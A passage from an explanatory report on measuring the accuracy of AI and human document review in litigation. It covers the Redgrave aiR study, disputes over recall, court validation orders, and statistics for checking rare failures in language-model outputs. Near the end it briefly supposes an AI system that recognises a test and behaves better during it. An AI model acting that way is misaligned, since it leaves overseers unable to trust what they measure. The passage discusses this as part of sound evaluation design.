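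Reiss, a lawyer at the firm, was the subject-matter expert. He read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either side's labels and found 73 responsive. The bracketed ranges in the table are the 95% confidence intervals that Cormack and Grossman report.

| | AI | People with active learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Responsive documents found | 64 of 73 | 47 of 73 |
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
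| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| F1 | 43% | 49% |
| Reported hours | 18 | 1,123 |

The AI's lead in recall is too large to be due to chance. But the human team had the higher F1, because the AI accepted many more documents that the expert rejected. If these rates held across the whole collection, the AI would hand over about 10,000 documents, including 7,200 that were not responsive, compared with about 5,400 for the human team, including 3,300 that were not responsive.

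Keeling blames the low precision partly on low richness, which was 7.3%. Cormack and Grossman reply that in the 2009 TREC exercise, where richness was mostly below 1%, the best teams had precision of nearly 70% or more. The arithmetic partly supports Keeling, since the same error rates produce lower precision when responsive documents are rarer. The TREC comparison is uneven, because members of the Waterloo team had read every document they submitted, while nobody checked the AI's selections.

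Both totals for hours are incomplete. The human team's 1,123 hours leave out the two days it later spent on the 10,595 documents that the software had ranked lowest. The AI's 18 hours don't include any reading of the documents it selected, which Keeling says "would be routed for potential human review". At the team's pace of about 31 documents an hour, reading all 10,000 would take some 330 hours. The AI would still have saved roughly two thirds of the labour, but the 98% reduction that Relativity advertises depends on handing over the AI's selections unread.

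### A perfect score from the team's own test

The human team had checked its own work with an elusion test, which put its recall at 100%. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron, an analyst for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, considers this the study's most important result. He objects that the review passed a standard check, used correctly, despite having missed more than a third of the responsive documents.

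The elusion test did not cover documents that reviewers had read and rejected, but Cormack and Grossman's figures can be used to estimate how many of the misses were in that group. The software ranked about 71 of the expert's 73 responsive documents above its cutoff, and the reviewers accepted 47. They had therefore read and rejected about 24 of the 26 missed documents, which corresponds to about 1,100 in the full collection. Only about 90 missed documents were in the unread part, and a modest sample of that part could easily contain none of them.

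Cameron adds that each wrongly rejected document also became a training example, which could have taught the software to rank similar documents lower. That risk is real, but the errors seem to have done little damage here, because nearly all the responsive documents still ranked above the cutoff. The test results were very misleading about the review, even though they were almost correct about the software.

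### The same documents under the same rule

*Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert* summarised the results of the Redgrave study. In October 2026, Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and argued that the study had not shown generative AI to be better than TAR. The human review was filtered TAR, because first-pass reviewers made the final decisions, while the AI's review was unfiltered. Keeling had earlier complained that Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article made an unfair comparison.

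The Redgrave team partly agrees. As Robinson quotes them, the 64% figure reflects the reviewers, quality checks and calibration together and is "not a property of the algorithm in isolation". The two sides disagree about whether the figure can still be used to rank the two technologies.

Cormack and Grossman calculated recall for both tools under both rules:

| | First-pass reviewer decides (filtered) | Tool decides (unfiltered) |
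|---|---:|---:|
| AI | 59.5% | 88% |
| Relativity's active learning | 64% | 97.2% |

The older software scored higher in both columns, but neither result is strong evidence of which tool is better. The filtered column mainly reflects the first-pass reviewers' decisions. They had accepted only 64% of the expert's responsive documents, so no tool could score above that. The AI lost a few more points because it failed to select some documents that the reviewers and the expert both accepted.

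In the unfiltered column, the active learning software reached 97.2% recall by putting forward 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection. A random selection of that size would have found about 76% of the responsive documents. The AI found 88% of them by selecting about 22% of the collection. If a party had handed over everything above the active learning cutoff, precision would have been about 9%. Cormack and Grossman themselves say that using the software this way would probably cost too much to be proportionate.

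It is better to compare how many responsive documents each tool finds for the same number of documents selected. Cormack and Grossman plotted this for every possible cutoff and found that, under the same rule, the older methods' results were within the sampling error of the AI's. They acknowledge that the AI does better than Relativity's active learning at some cutoffs. With only 73 responsive documents in the sample, "comparable" means that any difference between the methods was too small to detect, but it could still be several points.

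Their objection weakens the claim that generative AI is a better technology than TAR, but the practical comparison mostly still holds. A party that chose the AI workflow over the TAR workflow would still find more of the documents this expert wanted, with much less labour. The party would also give its opponent twice as many non-responsive documents. If it had the same first-pass reviewers check the AI's selections, recall would drop to 59.5%, and it would lose most of the extra documents the AI had found.

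### Two thousand labels instead of a prompt

Cormack and Grossman also tested S-CAL, their method of training a ranking on a weighted sample. They ran it 20 times, each time with 2,000 of the first-pass reviewers' labels and none from the expert's sample. On average, S-CAL found about as many responsive documents as the AI at both of the AI's usable cutoffs. The broader cutoff includes borderline documents and errors, and gives the 88% recall in the headlines. The narrower one includes only documents that the AI scored as responsive or highly responsive.

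Their article also reports how far each set of labels overlapped with the expert's. The F1 column uses the standard conversion.

| Labels compared with the expert's | Overlap | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| First-pass reviewers | 0.322 | 49% |
| S-CAL | 0.361 | 53% |
| AI, broader cutoff | 0.275 | 43% |
| AI, narrower cutoff | 0.421 | 59% |

S-CAL agreed with the expert slightly more than the reviewers who had trained it did. This is possible because software that fits one rule to 2,000 labels can average out some of the reviewers' careless mistakes, although it can't correct a misunderstanding they all share. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, though Cormack and Grossman point to similar findings from the Irish case.

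The AI had the highest agreement in the table at its narrower cutoff, which Cormack and Grossman don't mention in their conclusions. This result too could be partly due to chance, but it suggests that the AI could identify what the expert wanted reasonably well, and that much of its poor precision came from counting borderline documents as responsive. Cormack and Grossman object that a team has no principled way to choose between the cutoffs. With S-CAL, the team can base the choice on the software's own recall estimates.

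S-CAL also needs little computing time. The software converts the documents into features in less than an hour, and training and ranking then take eight seconds on ordinary hardware. At the team's pace, however, labelling 2,000 documents would take about 65 hours, more than three times as long as Mangum spent on the AI's instructions. A contract reviewer's hour costs less than a specialist lawyer's, so either method could cost less overall.

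Both costs stay about the same as the collection grows, while the cost of filtered review rises with the number of responsive documents. If the full Mallinckrodt collection of 1.4 million documents had the same proportion of responsive documents as the sample, Cormack and Grossman estimate that a filtered review could take ten times as much work or more. They couldn't estimate what the AI would cost at that scale, because Relativity declined to tell them how much use a subscription includes or what it charges beyond that.

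Prices elsewhere in the market suggest that AI review usually costs less per document than review by lawyers. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who gave prices for both put generative AI review in a lower price band. The respondents are a small group from the industry, and the survey compares price bands rather than the total cost of a review, which includes writing instructions and testing the results.

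### One expert's reading, and several interested parties

All these scores depend on Reiss's reading of an unusually difficult definition. The first-pass reviewers rejected about a third of the documents he accepted, and he rejected 61% of those they accepted. Cormack and Grossman point out that the results may therefore show how closely each side's understanding matched his, regardless of the technology used. Mangum, who wrote the AI's instructions, works at Reiss's firm and wrote the study with him. The reviewers worked for an outside company under the firm's supervision. Mangum and Reiss may have understood the definition similarly even if they never discussed a document.

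A second expert from another firm could test this by labelling the same 1,000 documents. If the AI's lead shrank under the new labels, some of it must have come from the shared understanding. The AI could still be useful in practice, because the lawyer who runs a case can write the instructions personally but can't read 45,004 documents, and the AI may reproduce that lawyer's reading more directly than 24 strangers could. However, that benefit should not be described as better general judgement.

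The choice of collection may also have helped the AI. Cormack and Grossman note that the press has covered the opioid lawsuits extensively, so the results may not carry over to a little-known dispute. A language model may have learned a good deal about opioid marketing from its training data. The first-pass reviewers could have read the same news, but they probably remembered less of it. Redgrave has kept its instructions confidential, so other researchers cannot repeat the AI's side of the test.

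Everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* promotes the Redgrave study as independent and offers customers a 98% cut in review hours. Cimplifi calls itself a neutral participant but sells AI-assisted review. Cormack and Grossman developed the methods that do well in their reanalysis. Robinson names Jeremy Pickens of the legal services company Elevate as a third author, and Elevate's *Generative AI vs CAL® in eDiscovery* (2026) compares continuous active learning with generative AI. Pickens also co-wrote *Beyond the Bar* when he worked for Redgrave Data. Robinson is chief marketing officer of a company that offers document review.

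These interests are less worrying because Redgrave gave its critics the data. The two sides agree on the main counts and disagree about what they mean, so outsiders can judge the dispute. Outsiders can't do this with companies' own success stories. Syllo (2025), which sells an AI review system, claims an average estimated recall of 97.8% over ten reviews, four of them at 100%. DISCO's *Am Law 100 Firm Achieves 89% Recall and 99.5% Precision* reports those figures for a review of 96,413 documents. Both claims could be accurate. But an estimated recall of 100% means only that a sample contained no missed relevant documents, and the human team in the Redgrave study had that score too.

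Lawyers are already using generative AI for review before better trials are available. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge declined in 2026 to give LinkedIn's use of aiR any special scrutiny.

### Ten labels that the expert changed

After Reiss finished his blind review, the Redgrave team asked him to look again at 151 documents that he had rejected and the AI had accepted. This time he could see the AI's reasons and quotations. He changed ten to responsive, moved six to borderline and kept his original decision on the other 135.

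Keeling presents this as a benefit of combining people and AI, since the tool drew an expert's attention to documents he had missed. He stresses that Reiss usually stood by his first decision and so was not simply deferring to the AI. Cameron draws nearly the opposite conclusion. If the ten changes were right, Reiss had originally missed at least ten of 83 responsive documents, or 12%, and the study had measured everyone against an incomplete standard. If they were wrong, the AI had led an expert to reverse correct decisions.

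The main scores use Reiss's blind labels, so the second look did not inflate them. Accepting the ten changes would raise the AI's recall from 88% to 89%. The human team's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten its reviewers had accepted.

The more serious problem is that every document in the batch was one that Reiss had rejected and the AI had accepted, so any change of mind had to favour the AI. The number of changes therefore can't show whether he was carefully correcting his own mistakes or found a fluent argument hard to resist. It would help to know whether the AI's reasons could also make him reject documents he had rightly accepted, but the batch included none of those.

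Reiss changed the labels on ten of his 151 documents, about 7%, but he might easily have also changed that many on a second reading without any help. Christman, the Virginia archivist, disagreed with himself on 901 of 2,798 emails when he read them again, and Grossman reversed some of her own decisions on documents she considered clear. Reiss's documents probably included many of the hardest in the sample.

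Cameron goes too far when he says that the study found automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it properly. The expert rejected the AI's argument 135 times out of 151, and so was clearly doing some checking. But there is other evidence that people like the reasons language models give. In an experiment by Pai and colleagues on three TREC requests, described by Omrani and colleagues, experts preferred a model's explanations to a human expert's without knowing which was which. A model's explanation can be clearer and more convincing than a person's and still support the wrong label. Grossman, whom Cameron quotes, points out that a citation shows that the AI looked at the right document, but not that it understood what the document meant.

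Cameron proposes repeating the experiment in both directions, with a second expert to decide which changes were right. In the Redgrave sample, the natural reverse test would have been very small, since the AI had missed only nine documents that Reiss accepted. Researchers could enlarge it by asking the AI to argue against its own label on documents where it and the expert agreed. They would also need the expert to reread some documents without seeing any reasons, to measure how many labels change anyway. If wrong arguments changed the expert's mind nearly as often as right ones, showing reviewers the AI's reasons would make their labels match the AI's more often without making them more accurate.

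## What courts have accepted and what they have required

American judges began approving TAR in 2012, when the main evidence for it was one comparison with law students and contract lawyers. They now almost always let a party use it on request, but they still disagree about what that party must prove about the results. Magistrate judges, who handle discovery for the trial judge, decide most of these disputes. Their orders are not binding in other cases, although other judges often borrow the reasoning.

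### From permission to routine

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012) was a sex discrimination suit against an advertising company that had about three million emails to search. Both sides accepted in principle that software could rank the emails, but disagreed about how to use it. The company proposed to train the software in seven rounds and show the plaintiffs every training document that wasn't privileged. It would then review only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, at an estimated $5 each. The plaintiffs objected that the plan had no standard for judging whether the results were reliable.

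Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved the method but not the 40,000-document limit, because nobody could know where responsive documents would become scarce until the software had ranked them. He gave five reasons for approving the method: the parties' agreement, the size of the collection, the superiority of software over manual review and keyword search, the cost, and the openness of the process. He cited Grossman and Cormack's 2011 comparison as support for the software's superiority, and he called it a myth that manual review is the gold standard. He considered the reliability objections premature because the plaintiffs could raise them once there were results.

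Peck also wanted to reassure the profession, writing that lawyers "no longer have to worry about being the 'first' or 'guinea pig'" (quoted in Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*).

Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck approved a TAR protocol that the opposing mining companies had already agreed on. He called a producing party's right to use TAR "black letter law", meaning settled beyond argument. Courts were still split on whether the requesting party could see the training documents (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, 2026). Peck didn't have to decide that, because the companies had agreed to share theirs. But he suggested that a requesting party could instead check a review by estimating recall at the end, looking for gaps in the production, or sampling the rejected documents.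 He also warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword search or manual review, because the cost of arguing about it could exceed the savings.

In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the requesting party, a city employee who alleged discrimination, asked Peck to make the city use TAR instead of keyword search. Peck agreed that TAR was generally cheaper and better, but refused to order it because the city only had to run a reasonable search, not the best one available, and the party producing the documents was entitled to choose the method. He added that declining to use TAR might someday be unreasonable, but was not yet.

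In *Hyles*, Peck relied on a principle from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, that responding parties are best placed to choose how to search their own files. He therefore declined to make the responding party use TAR when it didn't want to.

### Keyword filters before the software

Courts have also let parties shrink a collection with search terms before the software ranks it. In *In re Biomet* (2013), a set of lawsuits over hip implants, the manufacturer had used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million, removed duplicates, and applied TAR to the remaining 2.5 million. The plaintiffs said the keyword step had tainted everything after it and asked the manufacturer to start again with TAR on the full collection. Judge Robert Miller refused. The manufacturer had already spent about $1 million, and starting over would cost at least that much more to find what he considered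 a fairly modest number of extra documents.

He based that view on random samples. With 99% confidence, between 0.55% and 1.33% of the excluded documents were responsive, compared with between 1.37% and 2.47% of the original collection. The excluded set held about 15.6 million documents. At the midpoints of those ranges, the keywords had excluded about 147,000 of roughly 374,000 responsive documents before the software was applied, so the filter's recall was only about 61%. Both estimates are uncertain, but if they are roughly right, "modest" is hard to defend. The cost of starting again might still have justified the ruling.

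In *Livingston v. City of Chicago* (2020), women who had applied to be paramedics sued the city for discrimination. They wanted the city's lawyers to read everything its search terms returned or, failing that, to run TAR on the whole collection. The court let the city run TAR on the search results, reasoning, as in *Hyles*, that the producing party was best placed to choose the review method.

### Orders that demand proof

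Once judges had stopped arguing about whether a party could use TAR, the disputes moved to validation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024) settled one such dispute in lawsuits by passengers who alleged sexual assault by Uber drivers. Uber planned to use continuous active learning. Its expert was Grossman, and the plaintiffs' expert was Forrest, the consultant who criticised elusion tests.

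Forrest's ACEDS article describes the court as rejecting a proposal by Uber to test only the unreviewed set. The order doesn't record such a dispute. Both sides' drafts already covered samples of the documents reviewers had accepted, those they had rejected, and those nobody had read. (The article also cites the Uber protocol under the docket number of the insulin case discussed below. Pretrial Order No. 9 is entry 345 in No. 3:23-md-03084.)

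The court went further than the *Broiler Chicken* procedure by adding outside checking. The plaintiffs' reviewers could read every non-privileged document in the sample without knowing how Uber had labelled it. They would log any disagreements, and the two sides would negotiate before going to the judge. Uber also had to disclose the counts behind its recall estimate, not just the percentage.

The plaintiffs wanted recall below 80% to trigger talks about further searching. The court kept that threshold but added that, depending on what a review had missed, it could still be adequate with recall below 70% or be inadequate with recall between 70% and 80%.

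The court sided with Uber on other points, letting it use search terms before TAR and not requiring a separate training set, because continuous active learning doesn't need one. But it told the parties to work out how to measure "end-to-end" recall, which accounts for responsive documents lost at any stage, including those missed by search terms or human reviewers. The court based this on Rule 26(g) and referred to Uber's duty to "certify complete production". That wording is stricter than the rule, which requires a reasonable inquiry, though in the same passage the court asked only for evidence of such an inquiry.

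A New Jersey court rejected a narrower validation test on April 11, 2025, in *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation*. The plaintiffs allege that drug companies and pharmacy benefit managers, who negotiate drug prices for insurers, inflated the price of insulin. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that Express Scripts, one of those managers, wanted to validate its review with an elusion set that left out documents that had been through quality control. The plaintiffs wanted samples from the whole collection.

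Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh was reluctant to impose one side's validation method on the other. But Express Scripts still had to show that its own method was reasonable, and she found that it had not done so. The method risked "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations" (quoted in Exterro's *Court Clarifies Flexibility and Transparency in TAR Protocol Disputes*). She ordered the *Broiler Chicken* procedure, with samples from the full collection.

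Express Scripts kept its freedom on most other points. The plaintiffs had asked for a fixed stopping rule like the one in the Uber litigation, under which the review would pause once no more than 10% of at least 1,000 consecutive top-ranked documents were responsive. Singh preferred to leave the stopping point open until the review was under way. She accepted a commitment to aim for recall of at least 70%, and thought it too early to make the company disclose which group each validation document came from. But the company had to train the software on all its reviewers' labels for most of the review, and give notice before switching to quality-checked labels alone.

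### A language model makes the final decision

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the court gave the producing party much more freedom. Subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service accuse the company of monopolising its market. In May 2026, LinkedIn told them it would filter its files with 25 search strings and then run Relativity's aiR, the tool from the Redgrave study, on the results. When the subscribers asked for more detail, LinkedIn explained that it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final decision on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each label category. The search strings left 204,444 documents for review.

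The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the keyword filter, make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files of 19 employees, and compel it to disclose elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the labels. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests in an order she signed on June 30, 2026.

She followed *Biomet* and *Livingston* on the filter. The plaintiffs had objected to filtering in general but had not shown that any of the 25 strings was too narrow, so she told the parties to discuss the strings and return if they couldn't agree. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and she found that processing, hosting and reviewing all 19 sets would be a substantial burden. Holland & Knight (2026) conclude from this that generative AI has made discovery faster and sometimes cheaper, but not free.

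Beeler rejected the request for error rates on different grounds, treating it as "discovery on discovery", an attempt to investigate how the other side searched rather than the facts of the case. Courts generally disfavour this and first require the requesting party to identify a specific deficiency in the production. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents in the review, which she found insufficient. The parties' existing discovery order required each side to disclose whether it would use TAR to remove non-responsive documents. She classed aiR as a form of TAR, so LinkedIn had complied by naming it, and had gone further by answering questions.

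In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), now writing from a law firm, calls *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions. He also notes that the plaintiffs never challenged that use. They didn't argue that a person should confirm each label or that aiR was less accurate than human reviewers, so Beeler didn't rule on either question. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* adds that the order sets no binding precedent and rests on one record. A court that heard a direct challenge could reject machine-made final decisions without contradicting *Schulte*.

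### Who has to show the gap

The order requires the requesting party to show a specific gap before it can see a measurement of how many responsive documents the review missed. This is hard to do because only the producing party has the documents its review rejected, so only that party can make the measurement.

Forrest suggests that the requesting party look for missing documents by checking for suspicious gaps in dates, emails that mention a report nobody produced, and documents that other companies handed over but the defendant did not. He expects AI to make such checks affordable for small legal teams. These methods work when a missing document leaves a trace somewhere else. They are much less likely to reveal documents like the San Francisco memos that called an accident an "unfortunate situation", because nothing in the production would show that those memos existed.

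Toal and colleagues, whose firm often defends large companies, make the usual argument for the rule, which is that the producing party knows its own files best and courts should not second-guess its methods without concrete evidence of failure. Disclosure can also raise costs, because each disclosed number can start an argument about the sample, the labels and the margin of error, and the parties may end up litigating the search instead of the lawsuit. A producing party also has a fair interest in keeping unrelated documents private. Some parties may also decide not to measure error rates if courts order them to disclose every one.

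A party's knowledge of its files is a good reason to let it choose its search terms and train its software, but it does little to show that the party is right when it believes the search worked. The San Francisco lawyers had chosen the documents in their collection and still greatly overestimated the recall of their searches.

The cost argument is also weaker for error rates than for the other requests in *Schulte*. Running aiR on several terabytes of files would be expensive, but LinkedIn was already checking samples from each category of label. Combined with the size of each category, those samples could give a rough estimate of recall for the 204,444 documents, though not for anything the search strings had removed. Reporting the counts would cost almost nothing and would give the plaintiffs one of the checks that Peck had mentioned in *Rio Tinto* as an alternative to seeing the training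 documents.

Two days after Beeler signed her order, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson, in the same district, took a different approach in a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case against Uber that was unrelated to the passengers' lawsuits. He ordered Uber to hand over 300 random training documents that Uber's reviewers had labelled non-responsive, according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). Uber had produced about 18,000 documents and said it was a quarter finished. The FTC thought the implied total of 72,000 was "shockingly low" and suspected that Uber's reviewers were training the software too narrowly. Uber answered that the estimate left out Slack messages and that the total would be nearer 156,000.

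Uber's reviewers had marked about 10% of the documents as responsive. Uber said the rate was low because its search terms were broad, and the FTC said the reviewers were too strict. "There is no real way to answer that question without data," Hixson wrote. Uber also argued that the labels would reveal its lawyers' thinking. He replied that, by that reasoning, the responsive documents would reveal it too, so no party would ever have to produce anything.

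With 10% richness, the FTC can learn a good deal from a sample of only 300 documents. For every 1,000 documents the reviewers accepted, they rejected about 9,000. If the FTC finds no responsive documents in the sample, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 90 missed documents per 1,000 accepted. If it finds 30, the reviewers probably missed about 900 per 1,000 accepted. The sample can largely settle the dispute about the reviewers, but it doesn't measure what the software or the search terms missed.

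Hixson refused the FTC's other request, to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%, because Uber's deadline was only 11 days away.

The two rulings are hard to reconcile on the evidence alone. The FTC's argument was also mostly about numbers that looked wrong, though it had at least a partial production and a theory about the cause. Generative AI adds a practical difficulty, because a tool like aiR has no training documents to sample. A judge who wanted to follow Hixson in a case like *Schulte* would have to order disclosure of a sample of the documents the AI rejected, or of the instructions it was given.

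### What parties can agree to instead

The parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* avoided this problem by agreeing on disclosure in advance. A week after the *Schulte* order, a third magistrate judge in the same district, Robert Illman, approved their protocol. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes the terms for AI review. (ESI means electronically stored information.) A party must disclose:

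- the model, its version and where it runs
- any filters it applied first, and any file types it kept away from the AI
- all the instructions it gave the model, with any later change marked up within three business days
- how it validated the results, including a sample of the documents the AI rejected

Twigger writes in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that people must confirm the AI's privilege decisions and that the party must keep an audit trail. According to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), if a party uses search terms and AI together, it must say so in advance, and the other side can sample the documents left out.

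Disclosing the instructions is the most unusual term. Lawyers normally treat a review protocol as confidential work product, and Berman and colleagues advise them to label AI instructions as work product too. No court has settled whether that protection would hold if an opponent challenged it in a responsiveness review. An opponent who had the instructions could spot an overly narrow definition before the review ended, much as the FTC hoped to do with Uber's training documents.

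The validation target limits elusion, but low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall. The parties expect elusion of no more than 3%, based on a sample large enough for a two-point margin of error at 95% confidence. If the AI rejects 200,000 documents, up to 6,000 of them could be responsive, and a review that found only 6,000 responsive documents would pass with 50% recall. Estimating recall from samples of both the accepted and the rejected documents would have prevented this without much more reading.

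Minerva26 contrasts the case with *Schulte* and concludes that a party who wants error rates must negotiate for them at the start, because a court won't order them later. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) gives similar advice. The advice is sensible, but the claim about courts is too strong. Singh and Hixson both ordered disclosure or testing that the producing party had opposed. Sidley reports that Illman himself had required the parties in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) to disclose how they validated their searches.

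Negotiation also depends on both sides having something to trade. Two companies suing each other both have files to search, so each can offer openness in exchange for the same. A single employee or a group of subscribers usually has few documents, and so can offer little in return. Even well-funded parties may not agree. In an antitrust case against the health payments company Zelis, the *Joint Status Report* (2026) shows the two sides still disputing which kind of TAR to allow and how to validate the TAR and the search terms.

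### Ireland and England

Courts in Ireland and England took much the same position on TAR but put more emphasis on transparency. In *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn* (2015), a state-owned bank wanted to use TAR on about 680,000 documents in its dispute with the family of the businessman Seán Quinn. The bank estimated that manual review would take ten people nine months and cost €2 million. The Quinns objected that the software might miss relevant documents. Mr Justice Fullam found that TAR was at least as accurate as manual review on large collections, and probably more so. He allowed its use on condition that the process be transparent enough for the other side to follow.

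The first English approval came a year later in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* (2016), where the parties had agreed to use TAR on about three million documents and asked the court to approve this. Master Matthews, the judge handling the procedure, did so. He noted that the claim was worth tens of millions of pounds and that TAR would cost far less than manual review. He also said that he had seen no evidence that TAR was less accurate, and that some evidence in the American and Irish cases suggested it was more accurate.

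English rules have since gone further than *Hyles*. In the business courts of England and Wales, parties with more than about 50,000 documents to review may still choose not to use TAR, but they are expected to explain why.

English judges have been more careful about generative AI. In *Gormsen v. Meta* (December 2025), a claim on behalf of Facebook users, the Competition Appeal Tribunal neither required nor banned AI-assisted review. ComplexDiscovery, citing the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the tribunal did not consider the technology experimental or generally inappropriate where it supplements human review under rigorous checks. But the tribunal doubted whether language models could handle a case of that size and complexity. Using AI to assist reviewers is a more limited role than it had in *Schulte*, where people read only samples.

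### Approval is not a measurement

These rulings are good evidence of what judges consider an acceptable process, but they provide very little evidence of how accurate any of the methods is. Peck approved the plan in *Da Silva Moore* before the software had ranked any emails, and Beeler ruled for LinkedIn without seeing a recall estimate.

The agreement between countries adds less than it seems to, because the three approvals rest partly on the same small experiment. Fullam and Matthews both drew on *Da Silva Moore*, and Peck had drawn on the 2011 comparison. *Schulte* also cannot be cited as a finding that language models review documents well, since neither side offered evidence on the point.

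Courts have rarely required parties to validate manual review in this way. Lawyers certified it with a signature long before TAR existed, and opposing parties have often treated it as the safe choice, as the plaintiffs in *Livingston* did when they asked the city's lawyers to read everything. But in *City of Rockford* (2018), the court ordered sampling of the documents that search terms had excluded, and *Broiler Chicken* set the same test for manual review as for TAR. The order in the Uber passengers' lawsuits requires comparable validation for search terms, and its end-to-end recall measure counts as missed any responsive documents that human reviewers reject.

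In *Rio Tinto*, Peck warned against holding TAR to a higher standard. That warning could be met by asking less of the software, as *Schulte* does, or by asking more of people, as the orders that test every group of documents do. Under those orders, a reviewer's mistake lowers the score just as a bad ranking does. But nearly all of them arose because a party had announced that it would use TAR. A party that runs a keyword search and has contract lawyers read the results can usually still sign its certificate without estimating recall.

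## Using the same checks on other machine judgements

The validation orders work because an expert can estimate how well a review handled a million documents by labelling about 3,000. Companies now use language models to make other judgements in bulk, such as whether a post breaks a platform's rules. The same checks can work for these judgements, but only under conditions that lawyers in discovery can largely take for granted.

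### What makes a small sample informative

A discovery collection stays the same while people check it, so a random sample describes the documents the party will hand over. A chatbot keeps producing new outputs, so last month's sample may not describe this month's. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, whose content also changes, draws a new sample every day from what its users saw. Good results on earlier collections don't remove the need for a new check. Grossman and Cormack compare TAR to surgery, where patients need both a procedure that has worked before and tests after their own operation.

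Responsiveness is also a yes-or-no label, so a checker can count errors. A lawsuit has a subject-matter expert with the authority to decide which label is right, though the expert may be inconsistent. If nobody has that authority, a disagreement between a person and a machine doesn't show which of them was wrong. For example, a company measuring whether a chatbot's answers are politically biased might get a different error rate from each group of people it asked.

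The sample must be random, or at least give each item a known chance of selection. User reports are a poor substitute. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and how much violating content people saw, and they note that some users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it.

Finally, errors must not depend on whether anyone is checking. Review software has usually labelled the documents before anyone draws the sample, so it can't treat the sampled ones differently. People can, and the Irish barristers may have done so when they labelled elusion samples. The condition would also fail if an AI system recognised a test and behaved better during it. A larger test would not help, because the system would behave better throughout. Sampling outputs that the system had already produced in real use would be safer.

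### When failures are rare

Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs and 100 of them are serious failures. A random sample of 3,000 will contain none of them about 74% of the time:

(1 − 0.0001)^3,000 ≈ 0.74

A sample of 3,000 with no failures is consistent, by the rule of three, with up to 1,000 failures in the collection, ten times the true number. A team would need to check nearly 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, and about half the collection to estimate the total number of failures to within 20%. Grossman and Cormack make the same point with cancer diagnoses. About 617 Canadians are diagnosed each day, but a survey of 2,400 people would probably find nobody diagnosed that day, which would show only that the national number was below about 57,000.

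Ranking makes rare failures much easier to find. Suppose software scores every output for risk and puts 90 of the 100 failures in the top 10,000. The table shows three ways to allocate 3,000 human labels.

| Where the labels go | Failures expected in the sample | What the team learns about the other 990,000 outputs |
|---|---:|---|
| 3,000 at random from the whole collection | 0.3 | Up to about 1,000 failures if the sample has none |
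| 3,000 from the top 10,000 | 27 | Nothing |
| 1,000 from the top 10,000 and 2,000 from the rest | 9 | Up to about 1,500 failures if the sample of the rest has none |

From 27 failures in a sample of the top group, the team can estimate that the group holds about 90, give or take 28. If it reads all 10,000 outputs in the group, it will find all 90. But the 10 failures further down remain, and the team has no evidence that there are only 10. To show with 95% confidence that there are no more than 10, it would have to check about 236,000 of the lower-ranked outputs and find no failures. But if there are 10, a sample that large would usually contain two or three.

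Finding failures and estimating their rate are therefore separate tasks. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) deals with the first, using a light round of testing to decide which prompts to test further. This helps developers fix problems, but it doesn't show how many failures are left. Even a very low failure rate can matter, because people use language models so much. In a system that produced ten million outputs a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would happen 1,000 times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use.

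Testers with access to the model itself can deliberately make its failures more common. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied a model trained to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures, which was not enough to estimate the failure rate. Measuring the rates before and after this training by direct counting took a few hundred thousand runs. Their method reverses the change that training made to the model's word probabilities until failures become frequent, then uses those failures to estimate how often the normal model fails.

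In tests on 41 targets, 37 of the method's estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand. But the method requires both versions of the model, and amplification doesn't always reproduce every form of a failure. The method also can't be used on a fixed collection of emails, because nobody can make the responsive ones more common.

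### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

A team can sample risky outputs heavily and still get a valid estimate for the whole collection if it weights each group's results by the group's size, as in the *Broiler Chicken* procedure. If an expert finds nine failures in a sample of 1,000 from the 10,000 riskiest outputs and none in a sample of 2,000 from the rest, the estimated total is 90 failures. The upper limit is far higher, because finding no failures in the second sample doesn't rule out many among the outputs that weren't checked.

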